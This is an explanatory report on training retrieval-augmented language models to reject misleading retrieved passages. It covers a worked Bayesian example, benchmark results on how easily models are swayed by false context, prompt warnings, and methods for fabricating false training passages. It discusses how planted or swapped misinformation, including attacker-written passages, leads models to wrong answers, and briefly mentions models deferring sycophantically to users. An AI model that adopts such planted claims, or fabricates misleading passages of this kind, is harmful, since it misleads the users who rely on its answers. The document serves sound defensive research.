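# Training language models to discount unreliable retrieved sources without supplied trust scores

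## What the model must learn, and the evidence it has to learn from

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages of text from the web or another collection, and a language model answers a question with those passages in its input. Usually, the system selects the documents most relevant to the question, places them before it, and gives the combined text to the model (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *ReliableRAG*). The model that writes the answer is called the reader model, or reader. Developers add retrieval because what a language model learned in training has gaps and goes out of date. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, list ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews among the products that use RAG, and note that the retrieved text may contain misinformation, unverified claims and inaccurate machine-written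 material.

Some systems attach a trust score to each passage. Often there is no score, and the model has to use the text and its own knowledge to decide which passages to believe. Researchers have tried to train models to do this.

Suppose a user asks in which year the Sydney Opera House opened, and the search step returns four short passages:

1. Queen Elizabeth II opened the Sydney Opera House on 20 October 1973, after fourteen years of building work.
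2. The Sydney Opera House opened in 1959.
3. The Danish architect Jørn Utzon won the competition to design the Sydney Opera House.
4. According to the city's tourism office, the Opera House welcomed its first audience in 1959.

The right answer is 1973; construction began in 1959. Passage 3 is noise, meaning retrieved text that is irrelevant or unhelpful but does not assert a wrong answer. Passages 2 and 4 are misleading, meaning that each supports a wrong answer, whether by mistake or by design. A misleading passage that researchers create for training or testing, by altering a true passage or writing a false one, is called a counterfactual passage. Much early work on retrieval distinguished only between relevant and irrelevant documents, and Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) objected in *Why So Gullible?* that a relevant document can still be wrong. A reader can learn to skip passage 3 by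 checking whether it is relevant to the question, but passage 2 would pass the same check.

Memory, or parametric knowledge, is what the reader can answer from its weights without any passage. Its closed-book answer is the one it gives when shown only the question. If that answer is 1973, passage 2 contradicts it, which is a knowledge conflict between passage and memory. Passages 1 and 2 contradict each other regardless of what is in the reader's memory, which is a knowledge conflict between passages. *MillStone* (2025) credits this division to a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues. The survey also has a category for conflict inside memory, where a model answers the same question differently when it is reworded. That matters here mainly because it makes the closed-book answer less reliable.

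Retrieved documents can disagree without any of them being wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about Michael Jordan's birth year. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third gives a fabricated 1998. A good reader reports the first two years and leaves out the fabricated one. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts conflicts between passages into six types. One is misinformation, and others include conflicts caused by changes over time and by differences in granularity or perspective.

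Training aims to teach the model selective trust, which means rejecting misleading passages while still using correct ones. A model that ignored every passage would never be misled by one, but retrieval would then be useless. Training can cause overcorrection, in which the model moves partway toward this extreme and rejects correct passages, especially those containing information it had not already learned.

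### What a trust score would have supplied

A trust score estimates how likely a passage is to be right. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier systems that trained the model to follow credibility labels supplied with the documents, or that reduced the model's attention to documents with low scores. Their own system breaks documents into small factual statements and has a language model rate the credibility of each. Such a rating is useful, but to the extent that it relies on the rating model's memory and the same text, it is a second opinion. A score that draws on a publisher's past accuracy adds information that the passage does not contain.

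*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 language models scenarios in which the prompt included each source's track record. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The four Opera House passages come with no such record.

The same experiment also shows why a model may need training even when it can see the evidence. Zhang and colleagues asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which of two conflicting reports it would rely on. Then they swapped the sources' records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source in 99.5 percent of trials, but the swap did not shift its choices, whereas GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and reversed its choice every time. A model can evidently recognize a sign of reliability without acting on it, and selective trust requires acting on it.

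### Four kinds of evidence that remain

Without a trust score, the model can judge a retrieved passage using what it learned in training, the agreement among passages, the passage's content, and surface cues such as a named source or a confident style.

For the Opera House, memory is probably the best of these. If the reader answers 1973 without seeing any passages, and still does when the question is reworded, that is evidence against passages 2 and 4 before it compares them with anything. Memory is useful when the fact appeared often in the training text and has not changed since. It doesn't help with private documents, obscure local matters or events after training. It can also be out of date. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a common cause of conflict between prompt and memory, and in those cases the passage is right. Even when its memory is correct, a reader may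 not use it. In *ClashEval* (2024), on questions where the closed-book answer was correct and the passage wrong, Claude Opus kept its own answer 58.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 32.7 percent. These are old models, but the gap between them suggests that how much a model relies on its memory can be changed.

Developers add retrieval for questions on which a model's memory is poor, so memory gives the model little protection on the questions where it most needs retrieved passages. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found a pattern consistent with this. They asked 13 models questions with numeric answers, then attributed a different figure to a news site of high or low reliability, and recorded how far each model moved its answer. They define source discernment as the rank correlation between the size of the move and the reliability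 of the site, and truth discernment as the rank correlation between the size of the move and how much closer the new figure was to the truth than the model's first answer. Both were near chance, and models handled the new figures best on the datasets where their first answers were already most accurate. This is expected, because a model has no access to the truth and can recognize a lone figure as an improvement only if something in its memory makes the figure plausible. Their remaining measure, correct defense, is the share of correct first answers that a model keeps after seeing a false claim. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on it, which is a good reason not to report it alone.

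Agreement between passages is informative because writers who err independently tend to give different wrong years, so several giving the same year is a sign that it is correct. This corroboration counts only to the extent that the passages are independent. In the running example, a simple count favors 1959 by two to one, but passage 4 may well be a rewording of passage 2. Zhang and colleagues found that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, distinguished repeated from independent evidence when the prompt stated who had observed what. A second speaker relaying the same observation shifted its choices by 5.7 percentage points, while a second speaker with a separate observation shifted them by 58.7. Web passages seldom state who observed what. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) reports that repeating a claim from a less credible source was enough to reverse open-weight models' preferences between sources.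 Being outnumbered is also only weak evidence that a claim is false. In the Michael Jordan example, only one document mentions the professor, and it is correct.

A passage's content can show that it is unreliable. If passage 2 described workers laying the foundations the year after the opening, a reader could reject it without remembering the date. Reasons help because a reader can check whether they support the conclusion, and details help because each one in a false account may contradict something else. Passage 1 gives a day, a person and the length of the building work, which also explains the 1959 date in the rival passages. *MillStone* summarizes results from ConflictBank, a 2024 collection of 533,000 claims with supporting evidence. In those results, models reacted more to evidence whose dates or logic made no sense than to plain misinformation, and plausible conflicts close to what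 a model already knew confused it more than explicit factual errors did.

Content alone does not reveal that a passage is false if the person who made it took care or started from a true passage. Wang and colleagues created the misinformation in their test set by replacing the correct answer in retrieved documents with a plausible wrong one. Changing 1973 to 1971 in passage 1 would likewise leave the Queen, the day and the fourteen years intact, and only someone who knew when building began could notice that the fourteen years no longer matched the date.

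Surface cues are features such as a publisher's name, an official tone or a passage's place in the list. They are not evidence about the Opera House itself, and they are informative only if they correlate with accuracy in the text the reader encounters. The names of institutions often do, so it is somewhat sensible that the 13 open-weight models Schuster tested preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Other preferences seem less sensible. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested responded about twice as strongly to a site's popularity as to its reliability, though weakly to both. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports a consistent bias toward evidence that comes earlier in the input, whereas in ConflictBank the larger models favored later evidence. Position is unrelated to accuracy unless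 the search step ranks passages by quality. A cue that anyone can easily fake, such as the tourism office's name in Passage 4, is also uninformative.

It is hard to find out which of these cues a model uses by asking it. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) reports that people can rate how convincing a single paragraph is, but the models of the time could not express this in words. So the experimenters had to present conflicting paragraphs together and see which ones the models favored.

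### How much one passage should count

A small calculation shows how these kinds of evidence combine. Suppose the model, from memory, assigns a probability of 0.8 to 1973 (answer A), 0.15 to 1959 (answer B), and 0.05 to all other years combined. The search step returns only passage 2. Let r be the probability that the passage is reliable, and suppose that a reliable passage states the true year and an unreliable one states a false year. If the true year is 1973, an unreliable passage could state any other year; let q be the probability that it states 1959.

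If the true year is 1959, only a reliable passage will give 1959, and the chance of that is r. If the true year is 1973, the passage must be unreliable and must also have landed on 1959, and the chance of that is (1 − r)q. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, weights each chance by what memory held beforehand:

$$\text{odds of B against A} = \frac{0.15\,r}{0.8\,(1-r)\,q}$$

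| Probability that the passage is reliable (r) | Probability that a falsehood is B when A is true (q) | Odds of B against A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 6.75 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | about 1.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | about 0.19 to 1 |

If r is 0.9 and errors are scattered across different years, the reader should give up its fairly confident memory of the answer as 1973 and answer 1959. That is wrong here, but it is the right policy over many such questions. If r is 0.5, the reader should keep 1973, but only just. The passage still multiplies the odds of 1959 over 1973 by four, because an honest mistake would probably have produced some other year.

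An attacker who wants readers to believe 1959 will always write 1959, so q is 1, and a reliability of 0.9 yields odds of only about 1.7 to 1. If half of all passages came from such an attacker, passage 2 would not change the odds from memory at all. The passage should overrule memory only when its reliability is above about 0.57 if q is 0.25, or about 0.84 if q is 1. How much to believe a passage therefore depends on why false passages exist as well as how common they are.

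The model's memory supplies the 0.8 and the 0.15. A passage's content and surface cues raise or lower r, and agreement between passages can shift the odds further. At r = 0.5 and q = 0.25, a second independent passage for 1959 would multiply the odds by four again, to 3 to 1, while a copy of the first would leave them at 0.75 to 1. A trust score would have supplied r directly. The model doesn't need to do this arithmetic explicitly, but its answers should roughly match the results. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested language models against Bayesian standards and found that their confidence failed to reflect the unreliability of the evidence they received.

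### What no training can reveal

A user asks when a footbridge in a small town opened. The bridge did not appear in the reader's training data, so the reader has no memory to draw on, and the search step returns one passage, which gives 1931. If every year was equally likely beforehand and an unreliable passage is equally likely to name any wrong year, the other terms cancel and the probability that the passage is right is r.

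The limit does not depend on those simplifying assumptions. Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1931. In one possible history, that is correct. In another, the bridge opened in 1937 and a clerk mistyped the date. The reader receives the same text in both cases and has no basis for answering differently, so it will be wrong in one of them whether it accepts or rejects 1931. More examples, a larger model or a better training method would not help, because the information that separates the two cases is not in the input or in the weights.

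Training can still teach the reader a base rate (how often passages of a given sort were right in the training examples) and which cues went together with the false ones. These are averages over the researchers' collection, and they can be wrong for the text the reader meets in use. If half of the training passages were false but only one in twenty is false in practice, the reader will have learned an r of about 0.5 when it should be 0.95. It will then doubt many correct passages about footbridges it has never heard of, which are the passages the search step was meant to provide.

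## Measuring the untrained model, and what a warning in the prompt achieves

Training costs money and can make a model worse, so it makes sense to test the untrained model first. It may already reject most misleading passages, or adding a sentence to the prompt may be enough. Two benchmarks from the summer of 2026 show how to check. Learn2Discern, by Ashkinaze and colleagues, tests whether a model changes its answer more in response to better sources and better claims. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIST, which tests whether added text turns right answers into wrong ones.

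### Whether the model moves for good reasons

In Learn2Discern, the experiment from the previous section, a model can revise a numeric answer after seeing a news site's figure. That figure is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 4,248 questions come from two trivia collections, real search queries, an American opinion survey and World Bank statistics. The survey and the World Bank statistics supply obscure questions that a model is unlikely to have memorized, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Haiti in 1984. The 132 sites fall into six equal groups, one for each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels, so that the experiment can separate the effects of popularity and reliability.

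Its three metrics, source discernment, truth discernment and correct defense, each rest on an axiom about how a model should behave, and most of the 299 American chatbot users in an accompanying survey agreed with all three axioms. Truth discernment depends on a quantity called improvement,

$$I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$$

where $P_1$ is the model's first answer, $T$ the truth and $C$ the claim. Suppose a model answers that Africa has 50 countries, when it has 54. A claim of 54 has an improvement of 4, and a claim of 27 has an improvement of 4 − 27 = −23. Had the model first answered 200, even the false claim of 27 would be an improvement, of 119. A model whose moves bear no relation to $I$ has a truth discernment of 0.

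Over nearly 670,000 trials, the 13 models had source discernment between 0.019 and 0.06. Given two otherwise similar trials, they moved further for the more reliable site 51 or 52 percent of the time, where chance is 50. The distance moved correlated at 0.07 with popularity and 0.03 with reliability, so the finding that popularity counts for twice as much compares two very small correlations. Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which moved further for worse claims, to 0.22 for GPT-5. These two models also had the lowest and highest correct defense, at 0.53 and 0.92.

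When a model's first answer was wrong, the model moved away from the truth slightly more often than toward it (22.1 percent of all trials versus 21.3 percent). In another 20.1 percent, it did not move. Four of the five multipliers produce a false claim, so a reader would do better with a collection of mostly accurate passages.

Larger and newer models generally had better truth discernment. GPT-4o Mini scored 0.001, GPT-4o 0.08 and GPT-5 0.22, although Qwen2.5-14B did worse than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Source discernment showed no such trend, rising from 0.030 in GPT-4o Mini to 0.06 in GPT-4o, then falling to 0.032 in GPT-5. Waiting for a better model may therefore help with claims that can be checked from memory, but there is little sign that it will help with judging sources.

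The models have some information about the sites' reliability. When a prompt told them to rate a site's reliability before answering, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the researchers' composite of professional ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested whether the models were treating the claim as hearsay from the user. They presented the claim to two models as a search result, and source discernment did not change measurably.

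However, low source discernment is a less serious failing than it sounds, because reliable and unreliable sites in this benchmark are wrong equally often. Equal error rates are needed to separate the effect of the site from the effect of the claim, but they also mean that trusting the reliable sites more would not make a model more accurate on these questions. The score measures whether a model applies a rule that ought to help elsewhere. To test whether the rule does help, a developer needs a collection in which the more reliable sources are right more often.

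### One question under four conditions

MIST contains 1,000 questions. Sun and colleagues adapted 800 from existing tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and their annotators wrote the other 200. Each question appears in four versions. In one example, a shop sells packs of 8 for $14, 3 for $6 and 24 for $36, and the model must find the pack with the lowest price per unit. The clean version adds nothing. The misleading version adds that a solutions PDF marks the 3-pack as the answer, and the correct-context version adds that it marks the 24-pack, which is right. The irrelevant-context version adds that the handout is a draft with this entry missing. Because the question is the same in all four versions, differences in accuracy between them can't come from harder questions.

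The main metric is the correct-to-wrong rate, SC2W:

$$\text{SC2W} = \frac{\text{questions right when clean and wrong when misled}}{\text{questions right when clean}}$$

Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, answered 945 of the clean questions correctly. With misleading text, it got 331 of those (35.0 percent) wrong. It still answered the other 614 correctly, along with 11 questions it had got wrong before, so its accuracy in the misleading condition was 62.5 percent (625 questions).

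That last figure is worth computing for any model, because SC2W also counts answers that change by chance. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much weaker model, has an SC2W of 50.1, although its accuracy fell only from 39.5 percent to 32.3 percent. About 126 questions must therefore have gone from wrong to right after the model read a hint toward a wrong answer, so many of its changed answers are probably guesses. A developer can estimate how often answers change by chance by running the clean questions twice, with some randomness in the sampling, and counting how many right answers change.

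The table gives results for some of the models that Sun and colleagues tested, in percent.

| Model | Clean | Misleading | Correct context | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 | 86.1 | 98.5 | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0 | 84.7 | 97.9 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9 | 84.5 | 98.8 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 73.1 | 98.6 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0 | 69.1 | 98.0 | 27.1 |
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3 | 56.7 | 98.1 | 39.7 |

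Misleading text lowered the accuracy of all 23 models in the main comparison, by 17.1 points on average. A model's ability on the clean questions does not predict its loss very well. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 answer the clean questions about equally well, but 4.7 flips twice as often, which suggests that some aspect of training substantially affects susceptibility.

The average understates how often retrieved documents mislead models. MIST presents its misleading text in several forms, and GPT-5.5 flipped on 25.5 percent of the questions where the text was presented as a retrieved document, compared with 2.6 percent for a forum post and none for a user's stated belief. Qwen3-4B flipped on 52.0 percent with a retrieved document and 14.3 percent with a user's belief. The forms are used with different questions, which may explain some of this gap.

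*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared assertions from users and documents on the same questions and found a milder version of the same preference for documents. The study tested 27 older models on two datasets, and in 72 percent of the model-dataset combinations, the model relied more on documents than on users. A low score on a test of flattery toward users is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats retrieved text.

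MIST is also limited in what it can show, because its misleading and correct contexts match in style, kind of source and apparent confidence. A model can tell which solutions PDF is right only by working out the unit prices. This makes MIST a good test of whether a model will keep an answer it can work out for itself, but not of whether it can judge a passage about something it hasn't learned. A model that solved every question and ignored all added text would score perfectly.

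The correct-context condition should detect a model that ignores every passage, but it is less informative for strong models because they have few wrong answers to correct. Qwen3-4B got only 55 of the 1,000 clean questions wrong, so a correct passage could help only on those. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by separately measuring the share of wrong answers that a model replaces when it sees a correct assertion. Their averages ranged from 78 to 90 percent for accepting corrections, and from 31 to 41 percent for keeping a right answer when shown a wrong assertion. Most of these models usually accepted an assertion whether it was right or wrong. They mostly had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which probably made them easier to sway.

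### Newer models

The newest model in Learn2Discern is GPT-5, and the newest in MIST are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Two studies from October 2026 cover later models, using different tests.

Besides swapping track records in the experiment above, Zhang and colleagues varied other features of their scenarios one at a time. The table shows by how many percentage points each change shifted the models' choices, ignoring direction.

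| Model | Which source has the better record | Whether reports are independent | Which event came later | Order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | 8.2 |

GPT-5.4 responds strongly to independence but almost ignores track records. GPT-6 Sol does the reverse, at least in this design. In a simpler comparison, though, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42.3 points depending on whether two speakers reported one shared observation or two separate ones. A finding about one model or one arrangement of the evidence may not hold for another, so a developer has to test the model that will read the sources.

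In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave multiple-choice exam questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. For each question, they picked a wrong option that another model found plausible and added a claim supporting it. The newer models still followed such claims, far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Results from a lookup tool were particularly persuasive.

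They then added questions that the model had first answered wrongly, paired with a claim for the right answer, so that half the claims were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. Opus 5 would look much safer on a test with only false claims, but neither model shows much selective trust. With the trusted source, Opus 5 accepted at most slightly more than half of the correct claims, while Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all the claims, both correct and false.

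### What a warning achieves

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that its passages may be wrong. Sun and colleagues placed a fixed instruction before each question to warn the model that external context might be unreliable and to tell it to solve the task independently when the context conflicted with the problem. They tried this on two small models and got these results, in percent.

| Model | Clean | Misleading | Correct context | Irrelevant context | SC2W |
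|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with warning | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with warning | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 21.6 |

A warning of a few words greatly reduced flips, removing nearly half of Qwen3-4B's and about a third of Llama-3.2-3B's. It lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.7 points on clean questions and 1.6 points with correct context, and Llama-3.2-3B's by 0.5 and 1.3 points. Accuracy with irrelevant context rose for both models. The uncertainty on each figure is roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the losses are small and not measured very precisely.

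Sun and colleagues' results only weakly support their view that correct-context accuracy fell because the warned model discounts all context. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell just as much on clean questions, which had no context to discount. Correct context still raised its accuracy by 3.7 points over the clean condition, compared with 3.6 before the warning. For Llama-3.2-3B, the benefit shrank slightly, from 9.0 points to 8.2. It seems more likely that the warning disturbed the models a little in every condition. However, a greater loss of trust could easily go undetected on MIST, because few of its questions leave room for a passage to help.

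The results of Shapira and colleagues suggest that such a loss is real. They gave models system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) against deferring to the user. The prompts mentioned only the user, yet the models also became less willing to follow sources that the question described as reliable. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 across the four frontier models. These prompts addressed deference to the user rather than faulty retrieval, but the same effect could happen with any warning, because a model that cannot tell good passages from bad ones can respond only by relying less on all of them.

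More specific instructions can do better. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four alternatives to their basic prompt:

- Asking the model to rate the site's reliability first, and to move accordingly, raised source discernment to 0.089. Measured against the model's own ratings it was 0.46, so the models partly followed their own judgment once they had to state it.
- Asking whether the original answer was correct improved correct defense.
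- Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two of the truth-related metrics.
- Asking for a Bayesian update improved source discernment but made truth discernment worse, because the models moved too far and gave up correct answers.

Each instruction mostly improved what it mentioned, and 0.089 is still close to chance. The number of trials implies that the per-model scores given earlier pool all five prompts, so the instructions probably raised those scores a little too.

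Zhang and colleagues obtained much larger effects by adding material to the prompt in stages. Restating the relevant facts about each source raised the effect of swapping track records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts as a structured record made no clear difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence brought the effect to about 65 points in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never rose above 0.6 points, although the rule did increase the model's sensitivity to report independence from 36.2 to 58.2 points. In a system with no track records to restate, a prompt could at best reproduce this last effect, and someone would first have to work out which passages share an origin.

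As a control in the same experiment, the researchers also added irrelevant text of similar length. This alone cut Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to the order of the reports from 41.8 points to 16.0, so some of a warning's apparent effect may come from making the prompt longer. Every test of a warning should include such a control, but MIST's comparison has none.

MIST's warning tells the model to solve the task independently, which is good advice for a question about pack prices but cannot help when the answer depends on a fact the model doesn't know. A model that has no information about the footbridge in the earlier example must either accept the passage or decline to answer.

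For the questions that MIST covers, a training method has to be compared with the warned model. To beat it on Qwen3-4B, a method needs an SC2W below 18.3, with at least 92.8 percent accuracy on clean questions and 96.5 percent with correct context. On Llama-3.2-3B the corresponding figures are 21.6, 69.0 and 77.2. There is room for improvement, since the warned Qwen3-4B still gets about 170 questions wrong that it answers correctly without added context. But Sun and colleagues tried only one wording of the warning, and a few hours' work on the wording may produce a stronger baseline.

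## Building the training data: making false passages and mixing them with true ones

To train a reader, researchers need thousands of questions for which they know both the right answer and which passages are false. Web text doesn't have these labels, so they usually take true passages and make the false ones themselves. Their methods leave traces in the text, and a reader can learn to recognize those traces instead of judging reliability. Much of the work is making the true and false passages differ only in the answer they support.

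### Choosing questions and testing the reader's memory

The procedure starts with questions that have one settled answer. "In which year did the Sydney Opera House open?" is suitable because the answer is short, easy to check and won't change. Many researchers take questions from existing collections, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries.

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) started from facts instead. For their dataset, ConFiQA, they gathered heavily visited Wikipedia topics and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database of facts such as (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom). They allowed only one value for each combination of subject and relation, so that each question would have one answer. GPT-4 then turned the facts into 18,000 questions. These facts can go out of date. One worked example gives Joe Biden as head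 of state of the United States, which stopped being true in January 2025, so a reader trained on that label today would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

Next, the developer asks the reader each question without any passages, preferably several times and in more than one wording, because a single right answer may be a guess. If the reader answers 1973 nine times out of ten for the Opera House but gives a different year each time for the small-town footbridge, the developer records its memory as right on the Opera House and wrong on the footbridge.

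This test has to use the same reader that will be trained, because developers can't assume that it knows the facts. Bi and colleagues chose popular topics for ConFiQA so that language models would remember the facts well. But when *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on ConFiQA's questions without any context, the model correctly answered only about 32 percent of the single-fact questions and about 26 percent of those that require several steps.

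The developer then collects true passages. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, built a dataset called RAG-Bench from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. They retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each question and kept the question only if at least two of them contained the right answer, so one can stay true while the other is made false. This filter cut the Natural Questions training set from 79,168 questions to 40,551. The remaining questions concern facts that Wikipedia mentions repeatedly, which are probably also the facts that readers remember best.

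A passage can contain the right answer without supporting it. A sentence about an opera singer who visited Sydney in 1973 contains the right year but doesn't say when the Sydney Opera House opened. A developer can catch such passages by giving the reader model only the supposedly true passage and checking whether it can answer. Yuan, Huang and colleagues used this setup on RAG-Bench in *Efficient Prior-Guided Reasoning for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation under Conflicts* (2026). With only the true passage, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the reference answer to 79.2 percent of the TriviaQA questions, 60.5 percent of Natural Questions and 40.4 percent of WebQuestions. Differences in wording explain some of these failures, since the model scores 58.4 on WebQuestions under a measure that gives partial credit. Still, a developer should read a sample of the failures before concluding that a false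 passage has misled the model.

### Swapping the answer

The simplest way to make a false passage is to replace the answer with something else of the same type. Hong and colleagues credit the method to Longpre and colleagues, who used it in 2021. Applied to the true Opera House passage, it gives:

> Queen Elizabeth II opened the Sydney Opera House on 20 October 1959, after fourteen years of building work.

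Swapping is easy, and the developer knows exactly what has changed. RAG-Bench makes its misleading passages this way. However, the rest of the passage may no longer fit the change. Hong and colleagues found such mismatches in 27.5 percent of the swapped passages they examined. In one, the founder of Victoria's Secret is now Patrick Denham, but his wife is still Gaye Raymond. A swap can also leave the passage true. If Mark Twain replaces Samuel Clemens as the author of *Tom Sawyer*, the passage is labeled false even though it is true.

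A reader model trained on swapped passages may learn to reject clumsy substitutions, which helps against careless errors but not careful forgeries. To test how much the model relies on clumsiness, a developer can make an equally clumsy edit to a true passage while leaving the answer correct. For example, if the answer is a founder's name, the edit could change only his wife's surname. If the model then rejects the correct founder, it has learned to look for awkward edits.

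ConFiQA applies the swap to machine-written text. Bi and colleagues had GPT-4 write a true description that included the required fact, then replaced the answer throughout, including its aliases and grammatical forms. They started from a true description because a language model asked to write about a false fact may ignore or contradict it. One part of the dataset has questions that depend on a single fact, and the other two have questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts, of which the researchers changed either one or all. One question is about the head of state of Bobby Moore's country. In the false context, Moore is American and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, is the president of the United States.

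GPT-4 wrote both the true and the false versions, so style does not distinguish them. However, many of the false facts are outlandish because a replacement only has to be of the same type as the original. A reader model with little knowledge of American politics can reject a passage about President Komšić, and it may learn to reject only claims this strange. One can test this by swapping in near misses, such as an unsuccessful presidential candidate or a year close to the right one, and seeing whether the model still rejects the passages.

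Bi and colleagues built ConFiQA to train models to follow the supplied text even when it contradicts their memory, so the preferred answer follows the false passage. The passages can be reused to train selective trust instead by changing which answer counts as correct. According to *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), each question comes with a true passage and a false one, each with its own answer, and preference training can use such matched pairs.

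### Having a language model write the false passage

A language model can change the answer and adjust everything around it. Hong and colleagues used this method for a dataset called MacNoise. They told GPT-4 to rewrite a passage so that it still answered the question at about the same length but no longer supported the right answer. For the Opera House, the result might be:

> Queen Elizabeth II opened the Sydney Opera House on 20 October 1969, after ten years of building work.

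Construction began in 1959, so the ten years fit. In the sample that Hong and colleagues inspected, none of the rewritten passages had the mismatches found in the swapped ones. The rewritten passages also lowered accuracy more. GPT-3.5 answered 50.4 percent of questions correctly when no passages were false. When 35 percent were false, its accuracy fell to 22.7 percent with swapped passages and 16.0 percent with rewritten ones, both below the 32.0 percent it scored with no passages at all.

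In MacNoise, a language model wrote the false passages, while the true ones come from Wikipedia. A reader model can therefore do well by rejecting whatever sounds machine-written. It can also use length as a cue, because the rewrites were about 16 percent longer on average despite the instruction on length.

Hong and colleagues trained a small reader together with a detector that labels each passage as altered or original, and their results suggest that the detector responded partly to traces of the rewriting. On the GPT-4 rewrites, 96 to 98 percent of the passages it flagged were altered, and it found 63 to 69 percent of all altered passages. It examined each passage separately, so it could not have compared passages with one another. Memory is also an unlikely explanation, because the reader answered only 12 percent of the questions closed-book. Recognizing a right answer is easier than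 recalling it, though, so memory may account for some of the detector's success.

They argue that the detector does not rely on shortcuts, since a detector trained on one question collection also worked on another. But they had swapped the answers in the same way in both collections, so any traces of the swapping would have carried over too. In a further experiment, the detector could handle both swapped and rewritten passages only when it was trained on both.

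To check whether the generator's style distinguishes false passages from true ones, the developer removes the answers from the passages and trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups without seeing the questions. If the classifier does much better than chance, something other than the answer distinguishes them. The developer can fix this by having the model that wrote the false passages rewrite the true ones too, under the same instructions except that it must keep the right answer.

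Language models asked to write convincing falsehoods may invent sources, such as a nonexistent research institute. *Resisting Contextual Interference* describes checking whether ConFiQA's contexts were correct by "looking for made-up sources". If made-up sources appear only in false passages, a reader model can learn to identify false passages the same way, which will fail when a false passage cites a real newspaper. A developer can test for this by adding invented sources to true passages, removing them from false ones, and seeing whether the model's answers change.

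### Collecting real misinformation

RAG-Bench, ConFiQA and MacNoise all consist of deliberately constructed errors. The alternative is to search for real pages that give a wrong answer. Real errors have causes, which make some wrong answers more common than others. A careless writer might well give 1959 for the Opera House but would be unlikely to give 1946. Unlike random swaps, collected errors would reflect this pattern.

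Collecting real false pages is slow because someone has to establish that each one is wrong. Famous falsehoods are the easiest to find, but fact-checkers have usually written about them already, so the model may have learned the correction in training and can reject the page without judging the source. Collected misinformation also tends to concentrate on certain subjects and websites. If most of the false passages concern vaccines and most of the true ones concern geography, the model may learn to discount anything about vaccines. To expose this problem, a developer can match each false page with a true one on the same subject from a similar site, and keep some subjects out of training for testing. Because collecting real errors takes so much work, a small set of them is probably more useful for testing than for training.

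### Mixing the passages

According to Yuan and colleagues, each RAG-Bench training example has one true passage, two noise passages and one misleading passage. For the Opera House, these could be the true account of the opening, the passage about Jørn Utzon's competition win, another about the building's roof, and a false passage that dates the opening to 1969. Fang and colleagues usually used the most relevant retrieved passage without the answer as one kind of noise and a random passage as another. They found that random passages did comparatively little harm to capable models, so noise close to the subject is probably better for training.

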